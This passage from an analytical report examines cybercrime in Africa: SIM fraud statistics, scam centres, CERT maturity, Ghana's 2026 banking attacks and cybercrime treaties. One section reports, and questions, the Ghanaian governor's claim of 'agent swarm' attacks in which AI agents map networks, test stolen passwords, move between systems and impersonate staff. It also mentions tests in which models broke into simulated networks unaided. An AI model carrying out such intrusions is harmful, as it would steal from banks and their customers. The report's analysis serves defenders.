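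INTERPOL also reports 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and $3.8 million in losses in Kenya. Neither figure appears in the allAfrica story, which has the same headline as the one INTERPOL cites. Safaricom had put malicious swaps at 40 in every 750,000 transactions. At that rate, 123,000 malicious swaps would require 2.3 billion transactions, or about 40 for every person in Kenya. Unless one of the numbers is wrong, most of the cards must be something else, such as new cards registered in false names.

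The loss figure may be old. In February 2023, Kenyan detectives announced that a group had taken close to KES 500 million, or close to $3.8 million, through Safaricom's mobile platform (Abuya, 2023, *How Scammers Performed Fuliza Heist*). The match between that amount and the loss figure could be a coincidence.

Other Kenyan evidence is mixed. According to Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack*, thefts through mobile banking rose from KES 182 million in 2023 to KES 811 million in 2024. Yet Safaricom says fraudulent SIM swaps fell by 65% after it adopted a system that runs 18 automatic checks and no longer lets front-line staff decide whether to approve a swap. Both may be true if thieves now trick more customers directly. Safaricom's claim may be the best evidence here that a better identity check reduces fraud, but it comes from the company that runs the check.

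#### Tanzania's 19% fall

The Tanzanian figure comes from the national telecom regulator, TCRA, whose *Communications Statistics Report* (2025) counts 17,152 fraudulent call and text attempts in the first quarter of 2025 and 13,837 in the second. INTERPOL attributes the drop to stricter SIM registration. However, the story it cites has the same headline as The Citizen's *Mobile fraud attempts drop as awareness and reporting improve* (2025), which links the drop to awareness and reporting instead.

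The differences between companies also make it less likely that a national rule caused the fall. Fraud attempts fell by 3,281 on Airtel's network, almost as much as the net national fall of 3,315. They also fell at the state-owned company TTCL, but rose by 34% at Vodacom and by 67% at Halotel. The Citizen's *AI tool helps Airtel slash fraud cases by 56 percent* credits Airtel's fall to AI, so AI may have helped the defenders in this case.

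A longer series makes the 19% look even less informative:

| Quarter ending | Reported incidents |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 12,044 |
| September 2023 | 23,328 |
| March 2024 | 17,318 |
| December 2024 | 12,896 |
| March 2025 | 17,152 |
| June 2025 | 13,837 |
| December 2025 | 9,450 |
| June 2026 | 7,334 |

Tanzania already had biometric SIM registration in early 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Fraud incidents decrease in Tanzania*, and fraud incidents then nearly doubled in six months. Daily News' *Online fraud down by 28pc as measures intensified* reported that incidents had been falling for about a year when a minister ordered stricter registration in late 2024. By March 2025 they had risen by a third, and after a 19% fall they were still above their December 2024 level.

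The decline since September 2023 is much larger, at 69%, and may well be real. Registration, public campaigns and the blocking of fraudsters' lines could all have contributed. But it isn't clear what the regulator is counting. Daily News' *TCRA deactivates over 12,890 SIM cards* describes the December 2024 figure as the number of blacklisted SIM cards. If that description is right, the count could also have fallen because the regulator blocked fewer lines.

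#### Did Nigerian fraud move elsewhere?

Nigeria began to link every SIM card to a national identity number in 2020. Tech Economy reports that phone companies barred more than 40 million lines in March 2024 alone, and that the resulting unrest led to a pause in enforcement until a final deadline that September. INTERPOL says the policy significantly reduced fraud in 2024, and that the hotspots then shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania.

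The evidence for the shift comes from Sumsub (2025), a company that sells identity checks and publishes the share that look fraudulent. Its data partly support the shift. In 2025 that share fell by 54% in Nigeria, to 2.7%, according to IT-Online. It more than doubled in Mali and rose by 18% in Cameroon, reaching 4.9% in both countries.

The timing doesn't fit INTERPOL's account well, though. OCCRP's *Identity Fraud in Africa Rises Sharply, Deepfakes Lead* (2024) noted that Sumsub's previous annual report named Nigeria as Africa's leading hotspot in 2024. The fall came a year later and could be a delayed effect of the September deadline. But rates also fell by 42% in Kenya and by 60% in Algeria, so something other than Nigeria's policy probably contributed. One possible cause is a change in Sumsub's customers, since the company sees only the checks it performs for them.

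To show that offenders moved, researchers would need to find the same groups, devices or forged documents first in Nigeria and later in Mali. A rise in fraud in one country and a fall in another could also involve different offenders. INTERPOL presents Tanzania both as a success for stricter SIM registration and as a new hotspot for identity fraud. Both can be true, because the Tanzanian regulator counts calls and messages while Sumsub counts suspicious identity checks, but the two counts are little help in judging whether Tanzania's rules work.

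Tech Digest's *NCC clean up 59.7 million lines via NIN enforcement* reports that Nigeria's count of active phone lines fell by 59.7 million in 2024, but that part of the drop came from one operator correcting a long-standing error in its subscriber count. Nigeria therefore removed fewer lines than the total drop suggests.

Strict rules also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Many refugees in Kenya used SIM cards registered with a Kenyan's identity card. New regulations in 2025 forbade this but let refugees register with their own refugee cards, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Kenyan Government Tells Refugees to Stop Using SIM Cards Registered with Borrowed*. Without such an alternative, a campaign against false registrations would cut off some of the poorest customers from their money.

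### Where offenders settle

The best-known ranking of countries as bases for cybercrime is the World Cybercrime Index, which Miranda Bruce, Jonathan Lusthaus and colleagues published in 2024. They asked 92 experts about five kinds of crime: malicious software and other technical services, attacks and extortion, data theft, scams, and money laundering. For each kind, each expert could name up to five countries and rate the offenders there on impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country scores higher when more experts name it and when they rate its offenders higher.

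Russia came first with 58 points out of 100, followed by Ukraine with 36, China with 28, the United States with 25 and Nigeria with 21. Romania, North Korea, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India completed the top ten. Nigeria was the only African country among them.

This ranking does not fit a simple version of the claim. The United States and the United Kingdom have some of the world's most capable police, and none of Africa's most fragile states is near the top. Russia has powerful security services but rarely punishes people who attack foreigners. Offenders care about the chance of punishment, which can be low because the police are unable or unwilling to act.

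The index measures what experts believed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, not the number of offenders. Experts probably know most about criminals who attack the countries where the experts work. A Tanzanian group that robs only Tanzanians could therefore do great damage without any of the experts hearing of it.

In Tanzania, offenders seem to cluster for reasons that national institutions can't explain. In the second quarter of 2025, two regions, Rukwa and Morogoro, accounted for 62% of the fraud attempts that TCRA recorded, and a single district, Kilombero, accounted for 29%. The same laws, regulator and SIM rules apply in the rest of the country. Local networks that teach the trade and share contacts are a more likely reason, perhaps together with weak local policing. The Citizen's *New push for tighter SIM registration to curb cyber fraud* reports that participants at a meeting in Rukwa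 in September 2026 proposed a 24-hour wait before a person can register another line. This rule would slow down a fraudster who needs dozens of cards and would hardly affect anyone else.

#### Scam centres and the people inside them

There is better evidence from scam centres that offenders move in response to enforcement. In its April 2025 report *Inflection Point*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime described how the crime groups behind centres in Southeast Asia were expanding into other regions as pressure on them grew. Its African examples included raids in Nigeria, Zambia and Angola that uncovered operations linked to Asia.

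The raids show that such groups work in Africa, but not that they prefer its weakest states. A country without a functioning cybercrime unit may have scam centres that never appear in a UN report, because police find them only where they look. Nigeria, Zambia and Angola also have what a scam centre needs: large cities, good connections and many young people looking for work.

Some of those young people are victims too. New Lines Magazine describes a Zambian call centre whose organisers employed vulnerable Zambians in their early twenties, some of them probably trafficked. The workers read out scripts and steered people in places as distant as Singapore, Peru and the United Arab Emirates towards fake investment sites. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. There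 is no comparable estimate for Africa.

The exposure formula counts only stolen money, so it misses the harm of forced labour. Forced labour also makes deterrence less effective. A longer sentence for fraud does little to deter someone who cannot leave the building, and a worker who expects arrest has a reason not to call the police. Punishment can deter only the organisers, who are often abroad or out of sight when the police arrive. INTERPOL and the Dutch police have begun pilot programmes to rehabilitate young offenders, many of whom INTERPOL describes as exploited youths recruited through online scams.

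## How well can national incident-response teams cope?

A national CERT can help a ransomware victim recover sooner and can warn other organisations in time. The victim still does most of the recovery work, and no study seems to have measured how much damage a CERT prevents. In late November 2026, attackers targeted the financial sector in Ghana, one of Africa's better-prepared countries. Ghana's payment company and central bank acted within days and may have prevented large thefts, but only by suspending or restricting services that millions of people use. Some banking platforms were still not fully restored on 7 December.

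### From the first alert to recovery

Suppose staff at a district hospital arrive on a Monday to find their patient records locked and a ransom note on every screen. They call the national CERT, and the two share the work roughly like this:

| Stage | The hospital | The CERT |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports what staff have seen | Confirms that it is an attack and judges how urgent it is |
| Containment | Disconnects infected machines and blocks stolen accounts | Advises on what to isolate and what evidence to keep |
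| Investigation | Hands over logs and samples of locked files | Identifies the ransomware, looks for the way in and checks whether data left the network |
| Recovery | Rebuilds machines and restores backups, most urgent services first | Looks for a free decryption tool and helps check that the attackers no longer have access |
| Follow-up | Fixes the weakness and informs patients | Warns other hospitals, the police and CERTs abroad |

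The order of the recovery steps matters. If the hospital restores its backups before anyone has found how the attackers got in, they may lock them again. If it wipes its computers at once, it destroys the evidence of what the attackers took. A small hospital probably employs nobody who knows this, so an hour on the phone with an experienced responder can help a great deal, although the CERT can't supply backups if the hospital never made any.

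A rough formula shows where a CERT can make a difference:

damage = immediate loss + loss per day × days of disruption + damage to later victims

The immediate loss has usually happened by the time a victim calls the CERT, but the CERT can still shorten the disruption and protect later victims. The 2022 attack on Costa Rica cost an estimated $30 million a day for 56 days. If that estimate is right, restoring services one week earlier would have saved about $210 million, enough to pay for a large CERT for many years.

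CERTs can also prevent some attacks. The open administrative portal behind the 2024 breach at Namibia's national telecom company is the kind of weakness that outsiders can find by scanning the internet. Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, in *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, point out that the Shadowserver Foundation and similar organisations produce reports that CERTs can use. Even a team of three can pass on a warning about an open portal, as long as it knows whom to call and that person has the authority to close it.

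### How assessors score a team

Hountomey and colleagues wrote their two-part study for the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international network that supports cybersecurity work in poorer countries. The first part compares the main ways of scoring CERTs and countries:

| Method | What it assesses | How |
|---|---|---|
| SIM3 (Security Incident Management Maturity Model) | A single team | 44 criteria, each with a level from 0 to 4 |
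| Capacity Maturity Model, from a research centre at Oxford | A whole country | Five dimensions, with stages from "start-up" to "dynamic" |
| ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index | A government's commitment | 20 indicators, based on a questionnaire to governments |
| Estonia's National Cybersecurity Index | A country's readiness | 46 indicators, based on official or public evidence |

SIM3 covers a team's organisation, people, tools and processes. It rates each criterion from 0, meaning the team has not addressed it, to 4, meaning the team has formally defined the practice, applies it and has it assessed.

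An average of the 44 levels can hide serious weaknesses. A team at level 4 on half the criteria and level 0 on the rest, perhaps with a perfect legal mandate but no working tools, has the same average as a team at level 2 on everything. Trusted Introducer, a network that vouches for CERTs, therefore certifies only teams that reach at least level 2 on nearly every criterion. By March 2021 it had certified 32 teams, and another 361 belonged to its less demanding categories.

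The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, groups the SIM3 levels into three stages. It expects a team to take one year to reach the basic stage, two more to reach the intermediate and another two to reach the advanced. The stages put organisation before tools. At the intermediate stage, a team needs level 4 for its mandate, authority and responsibilities, but only level 2 for most of its tools. This order makes sense because good tools are of little use to a team that banks and ministries can ignore. However, it also lets a team rise some way up the scale mainly by producing documents, while a small, skilled team that has never written down how it works would score badly.

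The country-level methods reveal even less about how a CERT would perform, and none shows whether it answers calls outside working hours. In the Oxford model, the national CERT is part of one factor within one of the five dimensions. ITU's index records whether a country has a CERT but, as Hountomey and colleagues note, does not directly analyse the CERT's maturity. Only English-language sources count towards the Estonian index, which could make French-, Arabic- and Portuguese-speaking countries look less prepared than they are.

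### Sixteen teams that answered a survey

For the second part of the study, Hountomey and colleagues surveyed national CERTs in poorer countries and interviewed three of them. They received 28 responses, of which 18 were complete. After merging several from Trinidad and Tobago, they had answers from 16 teams, ten of them African:

| Country | CERT launched | Rank in ITU's index |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2008 | 17 |
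| Egypt | 2009 | 23 |
| Tunisia | 2004 | 45 |
| Nigeria | 2015 | 47 |
| Benin | 2017 | 56 |
| Zambia | 2012 | 73 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2009 | 75 |
| Botswana | 2020 | 88 |
| Malawi | 2018 | 97 |
| Togo | 2021 | 105 |

Every country except Togo had a national cybersecurity strategy, but only a few teams said that the strategy mentioned them. In an emergency, a CERT that is missing from the strategy may have to explain to a ministry what it is and why the ministry should follow its advice.

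Neither wealth nor experience explains the ranking well. Botswana ranks 32 places below Benin, although its output per person is about five times as high. Côte d'Ivoire ranks 19 places below Benin, although its CERT is eight years older. Comparing countries with similar incomes could help test the claim about weak institutions. Benin and Zambia, for example, have almost the same output per person.

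The sample leaves out the countries for which the claim matters most. It includes no state in Central Africa, and countries without a functioning CERT could not answer the questionnaire. Its "low-income" group also includes Mauritius, Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago, which each have an output per person above $20,000. The survey therefore probably makes CERTs in the poorest countries look more capable than they are.

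A count of African CERTs would depend on what qualifies as a CERT, and therefore would not fill this gap. AfricaCERT, the continent's association of response teams, has looser membership conditions than comparable networks elsewhere, so a member could be a round-the-clock operation or a few civil servants with other duties.

Hountomey and colleagues recommend inexpensive improvements such as open-source tools, mentoring by other CERTs and cooperation with universities. They also recommend seeking regional and international funding. The six training programmes and partnerships they profile all come from outside Africa, including some from the European Union, NATO and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. A CERT that relies on them can lose its training when a donor's priorities change. Open-source tools would still be available after a cut in aid, but a government would have to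 pay someone to run them.

### Does a CERT reduce the damage?

None of these scoring methods measures the damage a team has prevented. The World Bank's statistical work does not either, because it examined national commitment to cybersecurity and economic growth, not CERTs and losses.

Because countries set up their CERTs at different times, researchers could compare countries before and after they set one up with countries that did not yet have one. Recorded incidents would probably rise at first, though, because victims would have a new place to report them. A country might also set up its CERT right after a terrible year for attacks, and the following year would then look better even if the team had no effect.

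Researchers would therefore need outcomes that don't depend on reports to the CERT. One is how many days a known weakness stays exposed to the internet after a public warning, which outside scans can measure. Another is how many days hospitals, ministries or banks are offline after an attack. If both fell in countries after they opened a CERT, but not in similar countries without one, that would be fairly good evidence that the teams help.

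For now, the argument for CERTs is mostly practical. When one hospital is attacked, somebody has to warn the others, and it is hard to see who else would do it in a country where few organisations employ security staff. That is a reason to have a CERT, but it doesn't show how much a particular team achieves.

### Ghana's payment shutdown

Ghana is well prepared on paper. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that Samuel Nartey George, the communications minister, called it a "Tier One cybersecurity country" in Parliament. The phrase appears to refer to ITU's index, which now sorts countries into tiers. Ghana has a national team, CERT-GH, and a CERT for the financial sector, the Financial Industry Command Security Operations Centre. The Bank of Ghana runs the financial-sector CERT under the 2020 cybersecurity law, according to allAfrica.

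Officials described attempts to steal money, not a ransom demand, so the attacks of November 2026 may not have involved ransomware at all. The response still followed the same stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November | Customers of four banks report problems with mobile banking |
| 28 November | Several banks blame maintenance or technical problems; the central bank's governor speaks of "agent swarm" attacks |
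| 29 November | The Bank of Ghana confirms attacks and restricts withdrawals |
| 30 November | President John Mahama orders a task force to investigate |
| 1 December | The minister tells Parliament that the authorities know who was responsible |
| 3 December | The minister announces six arrests; eight banks are still without online services |
| 7 December | The task force's seven-day deadline has passed, and it is due to brief the president |

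About a third of Ghana's 23 banks still had no online banking after six days. The early dates come mainly from The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), and the figures for 3 December come from the Ghanaian Times' *6 arrested in connection with cyberattack* (2026).

#### How the authorities contained the attacks

GhIPSS, the company that moves payments between Ghana's banks and mobile money services, took the most drastic step. The minister told Parliament that GhIPSS had followed its own emergency procedures and suspended all online banking services. CERT-GH could not have ordered the suspension, because it only has authority to oversee and make recommendations.

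The Bank of Ghana then made it harder to withdraw stolen money. Its notice of 29 November, which Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals* reports, contained four main measures:

- lower daily limits on withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile money wallets;
- daily and monthly limits for mobile money agents;
- longer opening hours at bank branches;
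- identity checks at a branch for customers who needed to exceed the limits.

A simple calculation shows how such limits work:

most that thieves can withdraw in a day = accounts they control × daily limit

As a hypothetical example, thieves who control 1,000 accounts can withdraw GH¢10 million a day if the daily limit per account is GH¢10,000, but only GH¢2 million if it is GH¢2,000. The limits on agents also restrict the thieves when they turn electronic money into cash. A court order can take weeks, whereas these limits apply to every account at once and nobody has to identify the stolen money first.

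The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026) reports that the payment channels shut down in Ghana normally carry about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month. Transfers between banks make up 93% of that value, but more than 60% of the transactions are transfers between bank accounts and mobile money wallets, which average only about GH¢190 ($16). The shutdown therefore interrupted mostly small payments.

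The Bank of Ghana recommended other channels, including mobile money agents and USSD, the short-code menus that work on phones without internet access. But customers had already reported trouble with USSD, and the central bank had just capped agents' transactions. Ghanaian Times (2026) supported the limits in an editorial but warned that they would hurt people who depend on mobile money for small business, and urged the central bank to lift them as soon as possible.

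Nobody has published the cost of the shutdown, but a rough estimate is possible. These channels move GH¢3 billion a day. If delaying a payment by a day costs the people involved 0.5% of its value (an invented figure), stopping every payment would cost about GH¢15 million a day. That is about 20 times the average daily cyber losses recorded by Ghana's Cyber Security Authority in the first nine months of 2026, which totalled GH¢209.7 million, or less than GH¢0.8 million a day. The true cost may be much lower, partly because many customers could pay in other ways. Even at GH¢15 million a day, the shutdown could still be the right decision, because thieves with access to the system could have taken far more.

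#### Where the attackers got in

The weak point was probably a payment service provider, a company that handles electronic payments but may not be a bank. *Cyberattacks* (Ghana MMA, 2026) reports that, according to the Cyber Security Authority, the attackers targeted such providers and not individual depositors. A fraud consultant cited in *Ghana Hack Hit Payment Platform, Expert Says* (Diarra, 2026) also blamed a payment platform, though the central bank had not confirmed his account. Consistent with this, the ministry told banks to tighten security around requests from payment service providers and the banks that sponsor them.

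If so, the attackers may have sent payment requests through a provider that the banks trusted. Even a bank with good security of its own could then have received requests that looked genuine. This is a reconstruction, and the authorities have not published a technical account.

Ghana's central bank had seen the danger. In August its second deputy governor said that the connections between payment services made the system "a single attractive target", according to GNA's *BoG to strengthen cybersecurity support for smaller financial institutions* (2026). The arithmetic supports her. If each of *n* connected companies has a probability *p* of resisting an attack, and their chances are independent,

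chance that at least one fails = 1 − *p*ⁿ

If an offender attacks 60 companies and each has a 99% chance of resisting, the chance that at least one fails is 45%. If each has a 99.9% chance of resisting, it falls to 6%. Automation increases the risk because it lets an offender attack every company at little cost.

Fraud had also been moving towards payment service providers. allAfrica breaks down the Bank of Ghana's fraud figures for 2025:

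| | Cases | Change from 2024 | Value at risk | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 472 | −34% | GH¢57 million | −24% |
| Payment service providers | 24,124 | +54% | GH¢37 million | +95% |

The average fraud case in Ghana was worth about GH¢120,000 at a bank and GH¢1,500 at a payment service provider. This explains why the total number of cases rose so much while the value at risk barely changed. It also shows that better security at banks did not protect the customers of other companies.

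Supervision had only begun to catch up. The central bank's earlier security directive focused on banks. *BoG heightens effort to safeguard Ghana’s digital financial sector* (Ntow, 2026) reports that a revised version in March 2026 extended the work of the financial sector's CERT to other institutions. The attacks came eight months later, whereas ENISA allows a new CERT a year just to reach the basic stage. The central bank had also recently introduced rules for payment systems that are important to the whole economy, and *Cyberattacks test BoG’s new framework for SIPS* (B&FT, 2026) describes the attacks as a test of those rules.

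#### Did AI agents carry out the attacks?

The governor, Johnson Asiama, spoke at a bankers' dinner on the second day about "agent swarm" attacks, in which several AI agents split the work of an intrusion. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026) gives an example in which one agent maps the network, another tests stolen passwords, a third moves between systems and a fourth collects data. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) adds that the agents can use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools, which makes them hard to tell from staff.

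This may be technically possible. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the strongest models broke into simulated company networks without human help, although no security team was defending those networks. But the public evidence that it happened in Ghana is weak. The New Statesman notes that the central bank did not confirm the use of AI, yet finds the link plausible because several services failed within 48 hours. A simpler explanation for at least some of those failures is that GhIPSS suspended online services on purpose, so many banks would have gone offline together even if a single person had broken in by hand.

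Elhanan Owureku Asare, head of fintech at Ghana's central bank, said on television that financial institutions had reported more than 200,000 attempts to breach their systems in a single day, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks report 200,000 daily cyberattack attempts* (2026). An ordinary password-guessing program can make that many attempts, about 2.3 per second, without any AI. This much-quoted number means little unless we know how many attempts the same institutions face on a normal day. Like a security company's detections, it covers attempts that defenders noticed, most of which probably failed.

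Asare also called the threat a "global tech pandemic" and said that well-resourced institutions abroad were struggling too. He may be right, but officials have some interest in this explanation, because an attack that nobody could have stopped reflects less badly on bank supervisors.

The six arrests could produce better evidence. Investigators may find AI tools or chat records on the suspects' devices, and AI companies could check whether any accounts on their services were used in the attacks. Until then, the attacks are best described as possibly AI-enabled.

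### What the case says about capacity

Ghana's laws and agencies did not prevent the attacks. The minister argued that the right test was "our preparedness and our resilience", not prevention. That is a reasonable standard, and Ghana's results against it are mixed.

The authorities did some things quickly. GhIPSS used its emergency procedure, the central bank restricted withdrawals within two days of the first reported problems, and the minister announced arrests within a week. In the Kenyan SIM-swap case, an arrest took about 20 months. But a national emergency gets more attention than a theft from one pharmacist, so the speed may be weak evidence of how Ghana's police treat ordinary victims.

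The banks communicated poorly with customers. GCB Bank and Stanbic Bank blamed "system maintenance", while Fidelity Bank cited a technical problem. The banks may not have known the cause yet, and a report to the authorities could have satisfied Ghana's 24-hour rule. But customers who think their bank is doing maintenance have no reason to check their accounts for theft.

The government also announced toll-free numbers for reporting attacks. In Parliament on 3 December, the opposition's deputy whip, Habib Iddrisu, dialled one and heard a message that the number was incorrect. The Speaker tried it and got the same message, although the minister and another member had got through. CERT-GH already had a short code for public reports, so it is unclear why the public needed a new number during an emergency.

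Recovery took longer than many customers expected. The president of CSEAG, an association of Ghanaian cybersecurity experts, blamed banks that had never tested their response plans, according to Ghana MMA's *Banks’ slow recovery from cyberattacks exposes failure to test incident response plans* (2026). The Bank of Ghana's *Cyber and Information Security Directive* (2026) already required continuous testing, a head of information security and a separate security budget. If the association's president is right, Ghana had good rules that some banks did not follow. Researchers had found much the same weakness in the country's cybersecurity policies two years earlier.

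But restoration can also be slow because it is careful. Ghana MMA's *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline* (2026) reports that a spokesman for the Cyber Security Authority argued that banks should fix their weaknesses before reopening, even if this somewhat reduced public confidence. A hospital that restores its backups too early also risks reopening with its weaknesses unfixed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bank that stays closed is checking thoroughly or doesn't know what to do.

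The losses are still disputed. The Bank of Ghana found no indication that the attackers had compromised customers' deposits, while Iddrisu said many people had lost money and some had not received their salaries. Both could be right, because when a transfer leaves one bank and never reaches another, it looks like a loss to the customer even if nobody has stolen the money. The central bank says institutions must bear the losses, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). If they pay promptly, Ghanaian customers will fare much better than Mercy Kariuki in Kenya, who waited more than four years for a final ruling.

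Losses had been growing before November. The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) reports that the Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,604 incidents and GH¢22.5 million in losses in 2025, then 4,938 incidents and GH¢209.7 million in the first nine months of 2026. The average loss per incident rose from about GH¢4,900 to GH¢42,500. A few very large cases could explain the increase, as they did in Zambia and Nigeria, so the typical victim may not have lost nine times as much.

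Ghana was vulnerable partly because its institutions had succeeded in building a payment network that connects banks and mobile money companies. The Central African Republic has no comparable network for an attacker to disrupt. A country that is digitising may at first become more exposed even as its institutions improve, if new payment companies join the network faster than supervisors can check them.

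Only a similar attack on a country with a comparable payment network and a weaker CERT would show how much Ghana's preparation helped. The task force could make such a comparison possible by publishing when each bank detected and reported the attack, how long the bank was offline, how much the thieves took and how much customers got back. Opposition members of Parliament want an independent inquiry to check the findings.

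## Have cybercrime treaties closed the gaps?

Cybercrime treaties have closed one gap for some African countries. The 13 that belong to the Budapest Convention can legally ask dozens of other states to save electronic evidence before it disappears. Most African countries have no comparable arrangement. A United Nations treaty could provide one, but on 4 December 2026 it had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. Nobody seems to have shown that joining a treaty leads to quicker help or more convictions.

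### One fraud in three countries

Suppose a fraudster breaks into a supplier's email account and tricks a company in Ghana into paying a false invoice. The email server is in Germany, and the fraudster lives in Côte d'Ivoire. Ghanaian police can interview the victim, but they have no power to search a server in Frankfurt or arrest anyone in Abidjan. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, so they can proceed like this:

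| Step | What the convention provides | What the authorities still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that it is a crime | All three states must outlaw computer fraud and breaking into accounts | Officers who recognise the offence |
| Save the evidence | Ghana's contact point can ask Germany's, at any hour, to preserve the server's logs | A victim who reports before the logs expire |
| Follow the trail | Germany quickly passes on enough traffic data to identify the Ivorian phone company | Someone who can interpret the data |
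| Obtain the evidence | Germany hands over logs and emails through mutual legal assistance | A request that satisfies German law |
| Find the suspect | Côte d'Ivoire can order the phone company to identify its customer, and can search his devices | Forensic tools and trained staff |
| Hold a trial | Côte d'Ivoire extradites the suspect or prosecutes him itself | A court that accepts electronic evidence |

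Common offences matter because many states refuse to help unless the conduct is also a crime under their own law, a condition known as dual criminality. Preservation means ordering a company to keep particular data so that they aren't deleted during the slow process of getting permission to see them. Under the Budapest Convention, preservation at another state's request lasts at least 60 days.

Releasing traffic data early also helps investigators preserve records held in other countries. If Ghana learned only after months of legal procedure that the fraudster had connected from Abidjan, the Ivorian phone company might already have deleted its records.

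A treaty can shorten delays between countries, but not delays within one of them. Suppose the German company deletes its logs after 30 days and the victim notices the fraud on day 10. A formal request that takes six months would arrive too late, whereas a call between the contact points on day 11 would save the logs. But if the local police station takes three weeks to pass the case to Ghana's contact point, the call comes on day 31, after the logs have been deleted.

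All this does more to preserve evidence than to stop stolen money, which can leave a mobile wallet in under an hour. The UN convention covers the money more fully. It would give investigators a legal way to ask another state to freeze, seize, confiscate and return the proceeds of crime, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* explains. That could help with large frauds that pass through foreign bank accounts, like the attempted theft from the Senegalese petroleum company, but it would rarely come in time for a trader who has lost a week's takings.

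### The three treaties

| | Budapest Convention | Malabo Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | Council of Europe, 2001 | African Union, 2014 | UN General Assembly, 2024 |
| In force | Since 2004 | Since 2023 | Not yet |
| States bound or ready to be | 82 (2 June 2026) | 16 of 55 (October 2025) | 3 of the 40 needed (4 December 2026) |
| African states among them | 13 | 16 | None |
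| Contact points at all hours | Yes | Not required | Yes, once in force |
| Mutual legal assistance | Provides a legal basis | Encourages states to make separate agreements | Provides a legal basis, once in force |

#### Budapest

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, invites countries elsewhere to join its convention. INTERPOL's figure of 13 African parties is correct. Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria and Senegal joined first. According to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), the treaty then took effect for seven more in quick succession:

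- in 2024, for Cameroon (April), Tunisia (July), Sierra Leone (August), Benin (October) and Côte d'Ivoire (November);
- in 2025, for Rwanda (May) and São Tomé and Príncipe (October).

South Africa signed the Budapest Convention in 2001 but has never ratified it. Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles have been invited to join. Kenya's Cabinet approved accession in February 2026, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to share cybercrime information with 76 nations*. In June the government was still reviewing the results of a public consultation. People had raised concerns about privacy, sovereignty and whether Kenyan institutions were ready, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya moves closer to joining global cybercrime treaty after public review* (2026). Kenya's invitation is valid until October 2029.

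A second protocol to the convention would speed up the slowest steps, for example by letting investigators ask a foreign internet company directly for a subscriber's details. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four in June 2026, none of them African. Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco and Sierra Leone had signed but not ratified it.

#### Malabo

The African Union's Malabo Convention took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the delay to the treaty's structure. The treaty combines electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybersecurity, while African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection. A government that accepts only two of the three parts can't ratify the treaty.

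Suppose a country has a 60% chance of being ready to accept each of the three parts, and the chances are independent. The chance that it is ready for all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. In practice, a country that is ready for one part is probably more likely to be ready for the others, so the chance would be higher than 22% but still below 60%.

African states also disagree about what counts as cybercrime and have different standards for evidence, interception and mutual legal assistance. Several cited the Malabo Convention's inadequacy as a reason to support the UN treaty. Algeria chaired the committee that drafted the UN treaty and Nigeria was prominent in the negotiations, yet neither had ratified the Malabo Convention by October 2025.

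Low uptake may also reflect what the treaty offers. Members promise only to encourage agreements on mutual legal assistance, which helps investigators much less than an actual agreement would. Even if all 55 members ratified Malabo, the Ghanaian police in the example would still need another way to get the logs from Germany.

#### The UN convention

Nineteen African states signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and Mali and Rwanda signed the next day, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's register. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Nigeria joins global agenda against cybercrimes* names the same 21. Reports of the ceremony differ between 19 and 21. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, gives 19 alongside a worldwide total of 72, which includes the second day,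 so he seems to have combined counts from different days.

Mauritius signed that November. Madagascar became the 82nd signatory, according to РАПСИ's *Мадагаскар присоединился к Конвенции ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), a Russian news report of 7 September. That makes 23 African signatories. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the worldwide total had reached 96 by 4 December, and some of the 14 newcomers may be African. The rush is probably related to the deadline, since the treaty is open for signature only until 31 December 2026.

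A signature shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, 90 days after the 40th ratification. Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. No other state had ratified by December. After the ceremony, Tennant thought that reaching 40 "should not take long". The remaining 37 would take more than 13 years at the pace of the first 13 months, but the wait will probably be much shorter, because legislatures work slowly at first and many signatories may finish at around the same time. Russia, for example, planned to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026. African investigators still can't count on using it in 2027.

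### Who is left out

Combining the Budapest list of June with the UN signatures of early September gives four groups among Africa's 54 UN member states:

| | Had signed the UN convention | Had not signed it |
|---|---|---|
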